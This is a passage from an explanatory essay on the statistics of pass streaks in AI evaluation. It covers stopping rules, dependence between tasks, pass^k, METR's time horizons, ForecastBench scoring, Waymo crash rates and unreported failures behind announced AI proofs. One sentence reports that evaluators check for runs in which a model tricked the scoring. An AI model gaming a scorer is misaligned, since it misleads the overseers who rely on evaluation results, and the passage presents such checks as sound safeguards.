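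A tester who doesn't fix the number of tasks in advance, and continues until 59 passes come in a row, will eventually see that streak even from a system that passes only 90% of tasks. On average, this takes about 5,000 tasks. Repeating a fixed-length test after a failure is also misleading. A system with a success probability of exactly 95% has a 5% chance of passing a 59-task test, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five such tests.

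Littlewood and Wright studied a version of this problem in a reactor protection system. The system had to handle 4,603 simulated emergencies without failure to give 99% confidence that it would fail less than once in 1,000 emergencies. If it failed, the developers would fix the fault and test again. Repeating the same test can be too lenient after an early failure, even though it gives no credit for the earlier successes, because the failure is evidence of poor software. In Littlewood and Wright's Bayesian calculation, a failure on the 1,000th emergency means that the repaired system must handle another 5,635 without failure. They assume that the repair leaves the failure probability unchanged, since nobody knows how much it helped. This assumption is cautious unless the repair made the system less reliable.

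A tester who expects an occasional failure can plan for one. Ninety-three tasks with at most one failure support the same claim as 59 tasks with none. But the tester has to choose between these plans before testing starts. Someone who plans 59 tasks and extends the test to 93 only after a failure will accept a system with a 95% success probability 7.5% of the time, rather than 5%.

### When the tasks in use are different

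Suppose 53 of the 59 tasks were easy and 6 were hard. For the hard tasks alone, the bound is 0.05^(1/6), or about 61%. The 95% figure is valid only if about one in ten tasks in actual use will be hard, as in the test.

If the mix of easy and hard tasks will be different in use, the analyst can reweight the results by difficulty. In the 60-task log, the system passed 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. If one task in five will be hard in use, its expected success rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, with a standard error of about five percentage points, compared with 60% in the log. Strigini and Littlewood's *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997), written for the European Space Agency, recommends this method for systems with distinct modes of operation, such as launch and orbit. The method works only if the success rate within each mode, or each difficulty band, is the same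 in use as in the test. If the hard tasks in use are harder than those in the test, the 78% estimate is too high.

For a record without failures, this average would always be 100%, so the analyst has to reweight the bound instead. Bishop and Povyakalo derived a simple formula for this. Write wᵢ for the share of band i in use and nᵢ for the number of its tasks in the test. With confidence C, the overall failure probability is at most

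ln(1/(1 − C)) × the largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ.

The largest ratio matters because, in the worst case that could still plausibly produce a perfect record, all the system's weaknesses are in the band with the fewest tests relative to its share of use. If half the tasks in use are hard, the largest ratio is 0.5/6, and the formula gives a failure probability of up to 25%. The formula is cautious, and an exact calculation gives 20%, so the 59 passes that supported a 95% success probability now support only 80%. Passing another 24 hard tasks would bring the bound back to 95%.

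In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests, of which only six are of one rare kind. If that kind turns out to be ten percentage points more common in use, the upper bound on the failure probability rises from 0.1% to 4%. Adding 300 tests of that kind lowers the bound to 0.22%. If the test leaves out a kind of task entirely, the system might fail that kind every time. If that kind makes up 10% of use, no number of passes on other tasks can support an overall success probability above 90%.

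### A long streak in one session

If a system has a 95% chance of passing each task, independently of the others, its chance of passing 20 in a row is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. Suppose instead that it passes every task in nine sessions out of ten, but has only a 50% chance on each task in the remaining session, perhaps because of a faulty server. Its average pass rate is still 95%, but the chance that a session starts with 20 straight passes is about 0.90.

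If a session starts with 20 passes, it is almost certainly a good one, because a bad session would start that way only about once in a million times. An evaluator can reasonably expect more passes in that session, but the next session still has a one in ten chance of being bad.

Making the session longer doesn't solve this problem. If half of all sessions were bad, the system would pass only 75% of tasks on average, but a tester who ran all 59 tasks in one session would see a perfect record half the time. A tester who assumed independence would calculate that a system with a 75% pass rate had about a 4 in 100 million chance of a perfect record.

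The solution is to count sessions instead of tasks. If a system passes every task in ten sessions of six tasks each, it has 60 passes but only ten independent results. We can then say with 95% confidence that at least 74% of such sessions are free of failures. Raising that 74% to 95%, at the same confidence, would take 59 sessions without a failure. The calculation holds even if results within a session depend on one another, as long as the sessions themselves are independent and resemble those in actual use, including in length.

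Strigini and Littlewood give similar advice. They recommend choosing test runs long enough to be independent of one another, such as a whole phase of a space mission, and warn that a few very long runs may all happen to be of the same kind. Drawing partly on a 1996 paper by Strigini, they also describe how dependence misleads an assessor who ignores it:

- Positive dependence in the test makes the estimated success probability too optimistic.
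- Positive dependence in use makes the estimated chance of a long failure-free period too pessimistic, even if the success probability is right. In the example above, that estimate would be 0.36 when the true chance is 0.90.
- With dependence in both, the errors can partly cancel, and the final estimate may be wrong in either direction.

The right measure of reliability also depends on the consequences of a failure. Operators of a spacecraft need to know the average failure rate if each failure loses one photograph. But if the first failure would destroy the spacecraft, they need the probability of completing the mission without a failure, because it doesn't matter how many more would have followed.

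### Bounds that allow for dependence

An assessor may not know where one independent session ends and the next begins, or may suspect that separate tests still influence one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two unknowns. One is the overall failure probability x, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. Outcomes are independent if λ = x and positively dependent if λ is larger. The chance of n passes in a row is

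(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

For a system that fails 5% of tasks overall, this gives:

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance of 59 straight passes | Passes needed to support a 95% success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 5% | 59 |
| 50% | 20% | 112 |
| 80% | 51% | 280 |
| 100% | 95% | no number is enough |

In the last row, the system either passes everything or fails everything, so the first result determines all the others. A record without failures can't directly show how often failures follow one another, so the assessor has to rely on other evidence about λ.

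Salako and Zhao let the assessor be unsure about λ, for example by giving positive dependence a prior probability of 5%. They then calculate the lowest confidence in the system consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulate, this confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. This happens with any nonzero prior probability of positive dependence. Allowing for negative dependence, where failures tend to be followed by successes, has no visible effect, because a long perfect record is evidence against it.

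More success can reduce confidence because the worst case puts all the probability of perfect dependence on systems that miss the reliability target. Such a system has almost the same chance of passing a million tests as of passing one, while a system with a small independent failure probability would eventually fail. A long enough perfect record is therefore evidence that the system misses the target. The worst case is a very pessimistic assumption. An assessor who thought perfect dependence was just as likely in good systems as in bad ones would end up about as confident as before the tests, rather than having no confidence.

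A follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), describes two situations in which the cautious bound holds up better. One is when the software may be simple enough to have no faults at all. If the assessor gives the absence of faults a prior probability θ, and positive dependence a prior probability φ, confidence rises towards θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ), where b is the highest acceptable failure probability. With φ = 5% and b = 1 in 10,000, the limit is 93% if θ is 70%, but 67% if θ is 10%. Salako and Zhao don't expect self-driving software that uses machine learning to be free of faults, and it would be hard to justify a high θ for a language model either.

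A few isolated failures can eventually give more confidence than a perfect record, because recovering from a failure shows that the system doesn't fail every test after its first failure. With enough further successes, confidence can then approach certainty. Each failure increases the number of tests needed, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones.

AI evaluators can often keep these doubts small by starting every task, or every realistic series of tasks, in a fresh session on different days. If users will work in long conversations, evaluators have to treat each whole conversation as one unit. Assuming that tasks within a conversation are independent may lead to overconfident reliability estimates, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues warn, though their own records give little evidence of dependence.

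### Repeating one task and passing many

Even when all attempts are independent, the chance of passing one task four times can differ from the chance of passing four tasks once each. Suppose a system always passes half the tasks in a benchmark and passes each of the others half the time. Its average success rate is 75%. The chance that it passes a randomly chosen task four times out of four is ½ × 1 + ½ × (½)⁴ = 0.53. The chance that it passes four different randomly chosen tasks is 0.75⁴ = 0.32. The 0.53 figure applies to a company that has an agent prepare the same report every week, while the 0.32 figure applies to one that gives it new work each time.

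The measure *pass^k* is the probability that a system passes the same task in all of k attempts, averaged over tasks. It became common after τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of agents that interact with users, adopted it. It is easily confused with *pass@k*, the probability of at least one pass in k attempts. *WRIT* (2026) gives the usual way to estimate pass^k. If a system passes c out of n attempts at a task, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the c passes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. For eight passes in ten attempts and k = 4, this is 70/210, or 33%. Calculating 0.8⁴ instead gives 41%. That method overestimates on average because it treats the observed 80% pass rate as exact.

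*ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that if attempts are independent, pass^k for a single task equals its single-attempt success probability raised to the power k. Across a benchmark, however, pass^k is higher than the average success rate raised to the power k whenever tasks differ in difficulty, so a gap between the two is not evidence that attempts influence one another.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model made 20 attempts at every task, and the testers reset the databases each time. A model passed only if it made the right changes and no others. The last column below follows from the other two:

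| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Success rate on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 22% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but GPT-6 Astra passed far more tasks every time. It would be the better choice for someone who repeats a few known tasks, provided those tasks are among the ones it passed every time. For each of those, 20 passes out of 20 show only that the success probability is at least 86%, at 95% confidence. Neither model is reliable for a long series of different tasks. Even Claude Opus 5 would have only about a 1 in 3,500 chance of passing 20 randomly chosen tasks in a row.

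Other studies also find that agents often fail tasks they have passed before. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, the share of tasks passed in all three attempts was one-third to one-half of the share passed at least once. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 with one set of tools had a 96.5% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 77.1% chance of three successes. That study had only 17 tasks, so each task accounts for about six percentage points.

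*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed mixed outcomes in an older set of runs whose best model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Twenty-two models attempted 108 tasks that required tools such as calendars and spreadsheets, usually three times each. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three attempts, 12.5% passed every time, 65% failed every time and 22.5% had mixed outcomes. The average success rate was about 24%, so if all pairs had been equally hard, only about 1.3% would have passed every time. Among pairs with at least one pass, nearly two-thirds also had a failure.

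Lee attributes many of these mixed outcomes to agents gradually drifting away from the tools that most successful runs used. After a call to a tool outside that set, the chance that the next call was also outside it was 22.7 percentage points higher. This serial dependence within a single attempt doesn't make separate attempts dependent. Comparing runs of the same model on the same task rules out ability and difficulty as explanations. But Lee's claim that the drift *causes* failure is less secure, because nobody assigned the tools at random. An agent may turn to unusual tools because something has already gone wrong.

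*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats the average success rate as a measure of capability and the share of tasks passed on every attempt (pass^k) as a measure of reliability. Pass^k also rises when a benchmark has more easy tasks, so it is only comparable between agents that attempted the same tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures consistency by counting repeated failure as well as repeated success, so an agent that fails every task every time would be perfectly consistent but have a pass^k of zero.

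Repeating tasks can't replace testing more of them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore treats variation between tasks and variation between attempts at the same task as separate sources of uncertainty. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested a Claude Sonnet model on 87 tasks and found a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. With one attempt per task, the standard error of the average score would be 4.6 percentage points. Five attempts per task, or 435 in total, would reduce it only to 4.2, while one attempt at each of 435 different tasks would reduce it to 2.1.

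Claude Mythos Preview's 350 passes on Cybench came from ten attempts at each of 35 puzzles. If each pass had been on a different, independent task, the lower bound on the model's success probability would be 99.1%. But for predicting success on new puzzles of the same kind, the independent units are the 35 puzzles, so the lower bound is 91.8%. Even that assumes the 35 were a random sample of the puzzles the model will be given.

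## Judging streaks over months of releases and changing tasks

Claude Mythos Preview's 350 passes on Cybench came from one model and one fixed set of puzzles. The streaks people argue about in public, such as a chatbot that seems to keep getting worse or a series of new models that each seem to beat the previous one, usually run for months. Over that time, developers replace the systems, evaluators revise the tasks, and someone decides which results to publish. An analyst can rarely hold all of these fixed, so what they can conclude depends on which ones stayed the same.

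### A chatbot that seemed to forget prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In one test, they asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. A log of the June results would have 488 failures and 12 passes.

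The questions were the same for both versions, so the model had changed. But all 500 numbers were prime, and *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that a program that always answers "prime" would get a perfect score without doing any arithmetic. The article also reports a test with 500 composite numbers (products of smaller numbers), in which the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". It concludes that the model's answering habit had changed and that both versions were equally bad at the task.

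Chen and colleagues later revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. On the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version labeled about 99% of the numbers composite, so it did hardly better than chance.

The March version's 84% doesn't fit with guessing alone. If it still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites too. The two sets of composites probably differed in difficulty. The article used products of two primes and left out any with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of those have a factor below 30. Two-thirds are even or end in 5, so the last digit is enough to show that they are composite. The March version could apparently recognise many easy composites, while the June version called almost everything composite.

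Most of the drop came from the model no longer writing out its reasoning. The prompt asked both versions to think step by step, but the March version's answers averaged 638 characters and the June version's about 4. When Chen and colleagues removed that instruction, the March version's score fell to 59.6%, a loss that accounts for 24 of the 33 percentage points. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%, because its March version tended to answer "No" first and reason afterwards.

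Even on the revised test, GPT-4 did much worse in June than in March with the same prompt, which mattered to anyone whose software relied on that prompt. The test doesn't show that the model had lost the ability, since a different prompt might have worked. An evaluator can check whether a system is answering without regard to the number by reporting its pass rates on primes and composites separately. If it says "prime" with some fixed probability whatever the number is, the two rates add up to 100%. GPT-4's rates on the revised test added up to about 168% in March and 102% in June.

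Both models are now obsolete, and evaluators have more safeguards. METR runs each new model six times on every task, and programs and human reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring. But its list of updates includes only new models and corrections, not repeat tests of old models, so readers couldn't use it to tell whether a model had changed after its release. To detect such changes, evaluators still need to run reference tasks regularly, with a balanced set of correct answers.

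### Forecasting questions that keep changing

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests predictions of future events, so it can't use a question once people know the outcome. Epoch AI says the benchmark collects new questions and outcomes every night and regularly draws new rounds. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket, and a program generates its "dataset" questions from databases, for example of economic statistics. Some rounds are easier than others, so a system that joins in an uneventful month could have a long run of good forecasts.

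The starting point is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. ForecastBench subtracts each question's difficulty d, averages over the questions that the forecaster answered and adds a constant C:

S = average of [(f − o)² − d] + C.

On the tournament leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the market's own squared error on the day when forecasts are due. Dataset questions have no market price, so a regression estimates one number for each question's difficulty and one for each forecaster's skill, much like an item response model. The constant C gives a forecaster who always says 50% a score of S = 0.25. Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* converts the result to a percentage:

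Brier Index = (1 − √S) × 100%.

Always saying 50% therefore scores 50%, and perfect foresight scores 100%.

Suppose system A has an average squared error of 0.10 on questions where the market's error was 0.08, and system B has 0.18 on questions where the market's error was 0.20. Before adjustment, A looks much better. After adjustment with C = 0.077, close to a recent value for market questions, A scores 69% and B scores 76%.

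When an unlikely event happens, the question looks hard afterwards, even if the market's 5% forecast was a good one. That bad luck affects both the forecaster and the market, so most of it cancels out. A more serious problem is that a system that copies the market price has an adjusted error of zero on every question. It would score 72% in this example, so a run of good scores on market questions may only show that the system could see the price.

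The adjustment works best for systems that answered the same rounds. The best-known comparison is between AI systems and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. In early 2026 the superforecasters' score was 70.6% and the best AI systems' score was 67.9%. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, and the AI systems now answer entirely different ones.

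For market questions, the comparison assumes that the markets were equally good at both times. A score of 70.6% corresponds to S = 0.086 and 67.9% to S = 0.103, a gap of 0.017. If markets had become 0.01 more accurate on equally hard questions since 2024, every newer system would look 0.01 worse on market questions. For dataset questions, the comparison depends on forecasters who answered both old and new questions and whose skill stayed the same. A ranking of AI systems over the same months is therefore fairly reliable, but a gap of two or three points between AI systems and people who forecast in another year is not.

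### Task suites and the time horizon

METR's main measure of progress is the *50% time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically need for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula. If a task takes a human time t, the model's success probability is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

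Here h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response model with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. METR fits h and β separately for each model and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

The horizon depends on the whole curve, so a model that fixes its careless mistakes on short tasks could appear to get worse. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours but sometimes failed very short tasks. When METR changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, the estimated horizon fell to 9 hours, because those failures were no longer flattening the curve and stretching it towards long tasks.

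The tasks have changed too. For Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only 5 of those. It then estimated the horizons of 14 existing models again:

| Model | Original tasks (minutes) | Revised tasks (minutes) | Change |
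|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Since the models are the same in both columns, the differences come from the tasks, the testing software and chance. Horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looked faster, with the estimated doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. Combining old estimates for early models with new estimates for later ones would mix this effect with real progress.

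METR had also switched testing software, so it ran several models on the same tasks with both programs to separate the effects of the two changes. On the original tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. On the revised tasks with the new software, it was 119 minutes. The revised tasks therefore raised o3's estimate, while the new software, or chance variation between runs, lowered it.

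The choice of which models to report can also create a streak. METR counted 17 of 33 models (52%) as state of the art in its original results and 11 of 14 (79%) in its revised results. The share rose without any change in the models themselves, partly because METR skipped models that had been far from the frontier. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, so a long run of record-setting releases on it is weak evidence of how often new models fail to set a record.

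The upward trend is much more robust than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed far more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

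Equal steps in human time may also be unequal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) use data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. They find that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A series of releases whose horizons rise quickly within the 2-to-30-minute range may have improved only a little.

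### What human time leaves unexplained

Nguyen and Fithian's model splits a task's difficulty into a part that depends on human time, a part shared by its family of similar tasks, and a part specific to the task. The parts unrelated to time can greatly affect the measured horizon. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to about 7. Most of the drop came from removing a few optimisation tasks that Opus 4.5 had often failed and Opus 4.6 nearly always passed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 was also strong on other tasks of this kind.

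In a 2026 residual analysis, GPT-5.4 rated METR's longer tasks on about 25 features that might make them harder or easier for AI than their length suggests. These included whether an agent can check its score with little effort and whether it needs new ideas. The residuals were the average success rates of four recent models minus the rates that METR's curve predicted. Almost none of the features had a clear relationship with the residuals. The exception was whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, and that was barely significant on one of three measures. The uncertainty was wide, so these features may still matter. For now, an analyst can't adjust METR's human times for a short list of task properties and assume that this holds difficulty constant.

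METR's newest tasks make this problem larger. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an update from November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. If a model passes a long series of coding tasks and then fails several judgement tasks, the failures reflect a change in the kind of work rather than a weaker model. Success on the judgement tasks also depends on what human graders find useful.

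OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's own agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four human hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These bands hold estimated human time fixed, but not the kind of work. If 20% of the tasks in a band shifted from writing serving code (25% success) to monitoring training runs (79%), success would rise by 11 percentage points with no change in the agents. Such a shift would have to cover 43% of the tasks to produce the whole rise from 23% to 46%, so the agents very probably improved, though perhaps by less than the full 23 points.

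### Waymo's miles without a driver

A system already in use faces whatever tasks people give it. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over that distance, these rates amount to about 180 such crashes for Waymo and just over 1,000 for human drivers.

The human figure comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles on the same types of road in the same counties. Waymo then reweights that figure by the share of its own miles driven in each area, just as an analyst can reweight test results by difficulty. Without this step, cars that mostly drive in dense city centres, where crashes are common, would look worse than they are.

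Waymo also raises the human figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The benchmark doesn't account for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the comparison understates the reduction.

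The headline number also depends on the mix of cities. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco, 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had over all those miles. As the service grows elsewhere, the overall reduction could shrink even if the cars' driving doesn't change in any city. *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (Benzinga, 2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own figure for Austin is 84% fewer injury crashes. The two Austin results can both be right because they cover different years and kinds of crash.

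Three cities have a perfect record for crashes with a serious injury or death, which Waymo lists as a 100% reduction in each. The records are very different as evidence:

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% |

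The last two columns are calculated from Waymo's mileage and benchmark rates, assuming crashes are independent. At 95% confidence, the Los Angeles record supports a reduction of at least 70%, while the Atlanta record doesn't rule out a crash rate higher than that of human drivers.

The 82% figure has stayed the same through several releases. Waymo reported it at 170 million miles, again at 220 million (Waymo, 2026), and then at 271 million. Each total includes the earlier miles, so these aren't three independent confirmations. If the crash rate had doubled on the newest 51 million miles, the cumulative reduction would still have been 79%. The reduction on those miles alone is better evidence that performance held up. The rounded figures imply that it was between 80% and 85%, if the human benchmark per mile stayed about the same. Waymo also pools all its software versions, because splitting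 them would leave few crashes for each, and the total therefore can't show how safe the latest version is.

All these figures exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a separate comparison. Suppose human drivers have 1 injury crash per million freeway miles, Waymo's cars have 0.3, and a fifth of Waymo's driving moves to freeways. Waymo's overall crash rate would fall from 0.67 to 0.60 with no improvement in its driving. That rate would be 84% below the old benchmark for city streets, but 81% below a benchmark with the right share of freeway miles. On freeways alone, the reduction would be 70%. If Waymo's cars then stopped using freeways, their overall crash rate would go back up, and they might seem to have got worse.

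Analysing freeways and surface streets separately avoids most of this. Opening or closing freeways can still change which city streets the cars use, for instance because a long trip has to go through the centre, but reweighting by area corrects for some of that. We can still conclude that Waymo has had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the surface streets where it has operated, but we can't extend that conclusion to freeways.

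### Mathematical proofs and the failures nobody counts

In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and describes a rapid series of other proofs.

The difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis was clear long before any AI system attempted it, because generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it. Those failures are much better evidence of difficulty than anything in the solution. Measuring difficulty by proof length would have made the theorem look 229 times as hard before Anthropic shortened the proof.

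Successes on problems of known and rising difficulty say far more about capability than the same number on problems of unknown difficulty. Take a weaker system with ability 0 and a stronger one with ability 3, on the scale of the one-parameter item response model, and suppose that one of them passes five tasks in a row:

| The five tasks | Chance that the weaker system passes all | Chance that the stronger system passes all | Ratio |
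|---|---|---|---|
| All easy (difficulty −3) | 78% | 99% | 1.3 |
| Rising (−1, 0, 1, 2, 3) | 0.06% | 30% | about 540 |
| Unknown, either set equally likely | 39% | 64% | 1.6 |

Five passes on easy tasks are barely any evidence that a system is the stronger one, because the weaker one would usually pass them too. Five passes on the rising series are overwhelming evidence. If nobody knows which set the tasks came from, the evidence is nearly as weak as it is for easy tasks, because the weaker system could have produced the same streak on the easy set.

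A series of open problems doesn't necessarily rise in difficulty. Many specialists have tried and failed to solve some of them, such as the Riemann hypothesis, while others are open because hardly anyone has tried them. A list of 20 newly solved problems should therefore include how much work people had already put into each, although human effort is an imperfect guide to what is hard for AI, as METR's tasks show.

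Calculating a success rate requires knowing the number of failures. Announcements of proofs can omit the failures, because a proof is complete without them. Suppose a company's system attempts 200 open problems and has a 5% chance of solving each. It will solve about ten, and the public will see only those successes, in a row. A system that solves ten out of twelve would produce the same announcements. No test for runs can distinguish the two, because both records omit the failures. Waymo's record is easier to interpret because it includes the miles driven without incident.

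Repeated attempts at the same problem also matter. A system with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 99.3% chance of solving a problem at least once in 500 independent attempts. One correct proof settles a theorem however many attempts it took, but the number of attempts matters a lot to someone who wants to predict how the system will do on the next problem with only five attempts.

To support a claimed success rate, a laboratory would have to publish its list of problems before starting and report every attempt, including abandoned ones, with the computing budget for each. It would also have to describe the human contribution. If a mathematician chose the approach or rejected bad drafts, the success rate describes the mathematician and the AI system together, and the system alone may have a lower rate.
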